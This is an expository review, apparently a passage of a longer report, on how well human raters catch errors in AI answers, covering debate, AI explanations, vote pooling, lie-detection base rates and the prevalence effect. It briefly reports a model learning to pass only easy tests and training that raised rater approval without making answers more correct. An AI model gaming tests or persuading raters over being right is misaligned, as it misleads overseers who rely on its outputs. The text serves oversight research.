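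Other experts have made less use of what they noticed, or trusted the AI too much. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts agreed less with the faulty assessments, and their agreement separated correct from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.77, but they rarely revised their own ratings of the videos. A rating form should therefore ask directly whether the AI's output is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors were more accurate with the models' help but also relied on them too much.

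Checking this carefully takes time. Experts in Huang and colleagues' project spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a whole answer. Professionals often have too little time as well. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on a debt case in which the defendant has not responded, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). In that time, they check more than a dozen legal requirements against about 55 pages of documents. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% should have failed outright, 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

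Extra time may not help raters much if they don't know what to look for. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people became more confident in a model's long answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Source text, retrieved passages and AI explanations

Tools that point raters to the relevant evidence could save time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of support with 162 members of the public. Each participant judged 15 answers about science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation from another AI.

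Irons and colleagues reported how many verdicts were correct (accuracy) and how many answers people accepted (approval). With 30% of the answers wrong, the catch rate follows from these two figures:

catch rate = (accuracy − approval + 0.3) / 0.6

The acceptance and catch rates in the table come from this calculation, and the d′ values are approximations based on them.

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct verdict | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Verdicts correct | d′ |
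|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% | 86% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 81% | 83% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% | 81% | 1.8 |

People who saw the AI explanation caught far fewer wrong answers but accepted nearly all the right ones. Their d′ was only slightly lower than the other groups', so the explanation mainly made them more lenient. The passages made people a little more suspicious. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone looking only at accuracy could have missed the large fall in the catch rate.

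The AI that wrote the explanations was told to justify each answer, but it sometimes argued against a wrong one, which may be why people could still tell right answers from wrong ones. Many of the errors were also easy to spot with the article at hand, such as an answer that placed a Scottish study in Canada. When an answer summarised or listed several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation.

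An AI assistant can also give its own verdict and quote the evidence for it. Worledge and colleagues built one for the debt cases that linked to the relevant quotations and tables in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a long search through the documents, where errors fell by up to 62%.

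### Reasons that people can check for themselves

In one experiment, AI explanations helped people catch more errors and accept more correct answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 80 people in four groups of 20. Each person got ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and saw an AI's answer to each one. Four of the ten answers were wrong.

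| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Greater trust or suspicion alone could not have raised both of the first two percentages. People who saw the AI explanation also did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The second percentage counts only cases where participants rejected the wrong answer and also found the right one. A rater only has to reject the wrong answer, so the catch rate with AI explanations was probably above 47.5%.

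The groups were small, and the paper gives the same test statistic for the difference in overall accuracy and the difference in recovery from AI errors, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. The advantage in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the 47.5% needs confirmation in a bigger study.

The explanations did not have the same benefit in an experiment with visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who got AI explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. That was the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a smaller study of similar puzzles, people became more confident after reading or seeing an explanation, but no more accurate.

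Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A written explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check, and in Irons and colleagues' study, the people given AI explanations could not see the article. This is consistent with a result from Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game, where precise descriptions of the AI's move helped people more than vague ones.

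### Does it help to hear both sides?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

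Two experiments recorded people's answers before and after they heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

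| Experiment | Accuracy before → after a debate | Accuracy before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people with a single adviser ended up agreeing with it about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.67. People with that level of discrimination and no tendency to agree would have been right about 63% of the time, roughly as often as before they heard any arguments. After a debate they were right 70.1% of the time, so the debate seems to have improved their judgement and not just made them less trusting. Both the mainstream and the sceptical group gained about 7 points. Participants could question the AI systems, which could cite reference sources.

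Carro and colleagues' result looks larger, but the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Some of the 16-point rise could therefore come from people who became unsure of a wrong belief and guessed. Comparing the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, is more cautious. The percentages imply about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, so the 8.8-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points.

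People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debate study than in lie detection. Across everyone who had read a debate, including some who would later discuss it in groups, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would discard most of the data.

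Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results, as Carro and colleagues recount. Short debates did not help when judges lacked full access to the source text. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

A rater also usually knows which answer the system gave, whereas the judge of a debate may not know which side the system would favour. Recchia and colleagues tested the rater's situation. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a model they knew was usually right, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

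People who read both sides were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right on 75% of the questions. Those who read both sides caught more of the model's errors, but they were also less inclined to follow it in general, and a statistical test found no sign that they had become more selective. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, though, so they can't have rejected many more right answers. The evidence that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore mixed, as it was when people saw arguments for and against answers to exam problems.

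Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong (37.5%). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people had drawn out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. Asking the same thing in different ways can therefore expose some errors, but people still missed most of them.

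### Checks that do not rely on a rater's impression

For some answers, a rater can run a check and compare the result with what the AI wrote. In a small example from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), an experienced user of PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, answered 75 multiple-choice questions by running simulations. The user chose an option for 62 and got 60 right. For the other 13, no option matched the simulation or some information was missing, and the user recorded this instead of guessing. This was only one person, but the errors and gaps came from setting up the simulations, not from reading their results.

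Running a computer program on test cases works similarly, though how much it reveals depends on the tests. If a program fails on 10% of possible inputs, three random tests would expose the fault 27% of the time, and 34 tests would expose it 97% of the time. Wen and colleagues' raters wrote about three tests, and the official checks used about 34. Real tests are not random, however, and a model can learn to pass only the easy ones, as the model in that study did. Keeping some tests out of training helps.

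Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and reject answers that vary. In the on-device audit, agreement between repeated answers was a much better guide to correctness than wording. The method works for answers that a program can easily compare, such as a name, a number or a multiple-choice option. It is harder to use on essays, because two good essays can differ in many ways. It also misses any mistake the model makes every time.

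Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check. In a language such as Lean, the author writes each step in a form that a small program can verify, and the program rejects the proof if any step does not follow, however persuasive it sounds. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. The same method can prove that software meets a specification, if someone can write the specification precisely.

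| Check | Answers it suits | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running a simulation or calculation | Quantitative questions with a known method | Wrong inputs or assumptions |
| Running code on tests | Programs with a clear correct output | Faults that no test covers |
| Comparing repeated answers | Short factual or numerical answers | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics and precisely specified software | A formal statement that differs from the question |

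These checks cannot settle whether medical advice suits a patient, whether a contract is fair, or whether a summary leaves out something important. They can cover parts of such answers, such as a calculation or a quotation. The rater who accepted the wrong answer about open-access journals could have found with a text search that the article did not contain the answer's economic statistics.

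## What can ratings from near-chance judges still show?

Programs can't check many of the answers AI gives, so developers still ask people to judge them. Even if each judgment is barely more accurate than a coin flip, thousands of them might show how good a system is, and many judgments of the same answer might show whether it is right. How well either method works depends on simple probability and on whether raters make the same mistakes.

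### Accuracy rises when the answers improve

The accuracy calculation for lie detection is one case of a general model that Park and Levine published in 2001. If judges classify a share T of truths and a share L of lies correctly, and a share p of statements are true, then

accuracy = p × T + (1 − p) × L = L + p × (T − L)

The second form describes a straight line from L, when every statement is a lie, to T, when every statement is true. With the lie-detection averages of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points for every ten points added to the share of truths (or, for raters, of right answers). The line slopes upwards only because judges do better on truths, and it would slope downwards for judges suspicious enough to do better on lies.

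Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* lists a formal 2006 test of the model, which found that accuracy changed predictably and linearly with the base rate of truths and lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) then varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, with an average correlation of 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges talked with the speaker or only watched, or whether they already knew the speaker.

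Burgoon disputed the model in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015). According to the reply, *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, the two sides disagree about how sensitive people are to lies and whether conversation makes them more sensitive. This matters little for raters, who usually read an answer without talking to the system. The formula is arithmetic, but its assumption that T and L stay the same when the base rate changes could fail.

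People's judgments seem to shift with how much honesty they expect, though less readily when they expect to be deceived. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told judges that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful. Those who expected mostly truths leaned towards "truth" in their final verdicts, but those who expected mostly lies did not lean towards "lie".

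### Can approval rates reveal how good a system is?

A developer usually sees only how many answers the raters approved. Suppose, as a thought experiment, that raters treat AI answers exactly as the average judge treats strangers' statements, accepting 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. (Raters in actual experiments have accepted anywhere from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths of wrong AI answers.) If c is the share of answers that are correct, then

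approval rate = 0.61 × c + 0.53 × (1 − c) = 0.53 + 0.08 × c

A system that is right half the time gets 57% approval, while one that is right 90% of the time gets 60.2%. The second system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its approval rate is only 3.2 points higher.

Approval also does little to filter out mistakes. With the better system, 10% of all answers are wrong, compared with 8.8% of approved answers. About 88% of the answers that raters reject are right. A developer who discarded every rejected answer would lose 40% of the data and remove less than half of the errors.

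The formula can be turned round to estimate the system's accuracy from its approval rate:

c = (approval rate − 0.53) / 0.08

Dividing by 0.08 multiplies any error in the approval rate by 12.5. To estimate c to within 5 percentage points, the developer must know the approval rate to within 0.4 points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives the number of ratings needed when c is 90%:

n = 1.96² × 0.602 × 0.398 / 0.004² ≈ 57,500

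If experts could establish the truth about each answer directly, a random sample of about 140 answers would give the same margin of error. Each expert check therefore replaces about 400 ratings, so using experts might still be cheaper even if they spent a full working day on each answer.

Better raters can estimate c from far fewer ratings, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their acceptance rates for true and false claims. People who judged news headlines accepted 68.5% of the true ones and 32.8% of the false ones. Raters with those rates could estimate c to within 5 points from about 2,700 ratings.

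The figure of 57,500 also assumes that the developer knows both acceptance rates exactly. If the raters accept 63% of right answers instead of 61%, the approval rate will be 62%, and the formula will give an accuracy of 112.5% for the system. Collecting more ratings of the system's answers won't correct this error. Measuring the acceptance rate for right answers to within 2 points would by itself take about 2,300 ratings of answers already known to be right.

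The rates may also change from one version of a system to the next. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training raised approval by 6 to 14 points while the share of correct answers barely changed. Under this formula, a 6-point rise in approval would imply a 75-point rise in the share of correct answers. With raters this weak, a small change in how persuasive the answers are can affect approval more than any plausible change in how often they are right.

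### Does a majority vote help?

Instead of rating many answers once, a developer can ask several people to judge the same answer. Suppose the raters' mistakes are independent, so that once we know whether an answer is right, one rater's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. It seems natural to go with the majority, but Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, explain why this can backfire. If each of three people has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least two are correct is

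p³ + 3p² × (1 − p)

A majority of three independent raters is more likely than a single rater to reject a wrong answer if each rater's chance of doing so is above one half, and less likely if it is below. In the thought experiment, each rater has a 47% chance of rejecting a wrong answer, and a majority of three has a 45.5% chance. Larger groups do even worse, because majority voting magnifies each rater's slight lean towards acceptance.

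The last column of the table shows the best possible result if raters instead give finely graded scores, and the developer averages them and picks the ideal cut-off. Half of the answers are right.

| Independent raters | Right answers accepted by majority | Wrong answers caught by majority | Accuracy of majority | Best accuracy with averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 47% | 54% | 55% |
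| 9 | 75% | 43% | 59% | 64% |
| 101 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 89% |

Averaging helps because the raters' independent errors partly cancel out. With n raters, discrimination grows in proportion to the square root of n:

d′ of the average = √n × d′ of one rater

The last column starts from the average d′ of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo reported. Nine raters then have a combined d′ of 0.72. (The rounded rates of 61% and 53% imply a slightly lower d′, about 0.20, so the column is a little generous.)

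Yes-or-no votes also contain much of this information, but a majority is the wrong cut-off. Out of 101 raters, about 62 will approve a typical right answer and about 54 will approve a typical wrong one, so both get a majority. A developer who requires at least 58 approvals will accept 80% of right answers and reject 79% of wrong ones. To find that cut-off, the developer needs some answers already known to be right or wrong.

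Epping and colleagues tried something similar on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabeled images. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability. Mixed in were images with known answers, on which participants got feedback. The researchers used these to correct the probabilities:

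ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original estimate and q is the corrected one. Changing β moves all the estimates up or down, and changing α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers first corrected each person's estimates, then averaged nine of the corrected estimates and corrected the average.

When cancerous cells were equally rare among the feedback images, nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected averages missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy cells. Without the second correction, the averages missed about 55%. But individual participants did far better than chance, missing 35% to 40% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagging 10% to 15% of healthy ones. If each rater were close to guessing, the ratings would contain less information for the method to combine.

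Even rough scores can help a developer decide which answers to send to an expert. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and nine independent raters, each with a d′ of 0.24, score every answer. The tenth of answers with the lowest average scores would contain about 25% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

### What if everyone makes the same mistake?

These gains depend on raters making different mistakes. If a confident tone or an invented statistic makes a wrong answer look right to one person, it will probably do the same to the next. Let r be the correlation between two raters' impressions of the same answer, once the effect of its being right or wrong has been removed. Averaging then gives

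d′ of the average = d′ of one rater / √(r + (1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.2 and a d′ of 0.24, nine raters reach at most 59% accuracy instead of 64%. Hiring more raters never raises accuracy above about 61%, because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each rater but not the errors they all share.

Research on lies suggests that judges often share impressions, since some speakers seem honest to almost everyone. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* used more than 45,000 judgements to separate the effects of the judge, the speaker and the particular statement. It did not support the claim that accuracy depends on who is speaking, so the particular statement is a likely source of shared mistakes. Raters of AI answers may share even more mistakes, because the same training can give thousands of answers a similar style.

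A reward model, which learns to predict raters' preferences, has the same problem. It pools many verdicts on different answers, so it could learn that correct answers get slightly better ratings even if no single rater is reliable. But in the thought experiment, being correct raises an answer's approval by only 8 points. If greater length or a firmer tone raises approval by 10 points, it will affect the ratings more than correctness does.

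### Discussion instead of voting

Klein and Epley (2015) tested whether people detect lies better when they can discuss their reasons as well as their verdicts. In their first two experiments, people watched videos of speakers and judged each statement either alone or after discussing it in a group of three. Groups were right 61.7% and 60.3% of the time, compared with about 53.6% for individuals in both experiments, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015).

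Combining three separate judgements had almost no effect, giving 54% accuracy in the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*. By the formula for independent raters, you would need to average about 11 people's scores to match three people who talked. The groups caught 63.9% of lies and individuals caught 51.2%, while the two did about equally well on truths. Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain this difference, because it would have lowered the groups' accuracy on truths.

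Discussion helped less with serious lies. In the third experiment, participants watched *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Its contestants judge each other's honesty for prizes of up to about £100,000, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. Groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%, both close to chance.

Other studies have mixed results. In *Individual and small group accuracy*, Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004) report that groups of six were better than individuals at recognising lies but not truths. People who had been in a group also became more confident in their ability. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues cite two studies in which groups did no better than individuals. One tested pairs, and the other tested groups of three to six but used only two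 speakers.

Hamlin and colleagues' experiment is closest to what a rating company could organise, because it used written statements and the group members never met. Participants judged 16 accounts of holidays, half of them invented, then saw the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants before deciding again. Accuracy rose by 1.0, 2.8, 3.1 and 4.3 points respectively. All but the first gain were statistically significant, but the differences between group sizes were not. People were no more likely to change their minds when more of the others disagreed with them, so they don't seem to have simply followed the majority.

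The researchers had chosen accounts that about 60% of people judged correctly, because they expected groups to help only if the members had something to contribute. For accounts that mislead most readers, discussion could spread the mistake. *Thinking together* is more relevant to factual answers because it had people judge news stories. After discussing the stories in small groups, people recognised fake news better than they had beforehand, and better than after extra time to think alone. Someone in the group may know a fact that the others don't, which is more likely to help with a news story or an AI answer than with a stranger's account of a holiday.

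### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

The approval formula assumes that raters catch the same share of wrong answers however rare those answers are. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage X-rays, gives reason to doubt this. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff.

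In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies found larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

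According to Caruso and colleagues, the leading explanation is that people become less willing to call something a target and also give up searching sooner. A rater reading a long report from a system that is usually right could do both.

Such a change would distort approval rates. Suppose raters in the thought experiment come to expect right answers as the system improves, and start accepting 75% of them instead of 61%. If their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same, they will also accept about 68% of wrong answers instead of 53%. Once 90% of the system's answers are correct, they would approve 74% of all answers instead of 60%. Most of the rise from the original 57% would come from the raters' changed expectations.

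Feedback seems to matter a good deal. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Some sorting experiments without feedback found the reverse. As clear examples of a category became rare, people included more borderline cases in it. A rater who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start to reject answers for trivial faults.

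Pooling verdicts can make the prevalence effect worse. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the blood cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Because this was more than half, the miss rate under majority voting rose as the researchers increased the number of votes from one to seven.

Developers can counter the effect by including more wrong answers among the items raters get feedback on. On DiagnosUs, participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one, even though the unlabeled images had not changed, but they also raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets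 with feedback raised detection, and these increased false alarms too.

No published study seems to have tested the prevalence effect in people who check AI answers. In the nearest experiment, from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written summaries of companies' quarterly results. Some summaries contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up each line in the original accounts, and the experimenters counted how often it did. When 5% of the summaries contained an error, a full check would have taken 27 minutes, while skipping it would have lost an expected 30 minutes. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of cases. The same design would work with people, and would show whether raters look up fewer facts as errors become rare or look up just as many and become more lenient about what they find.
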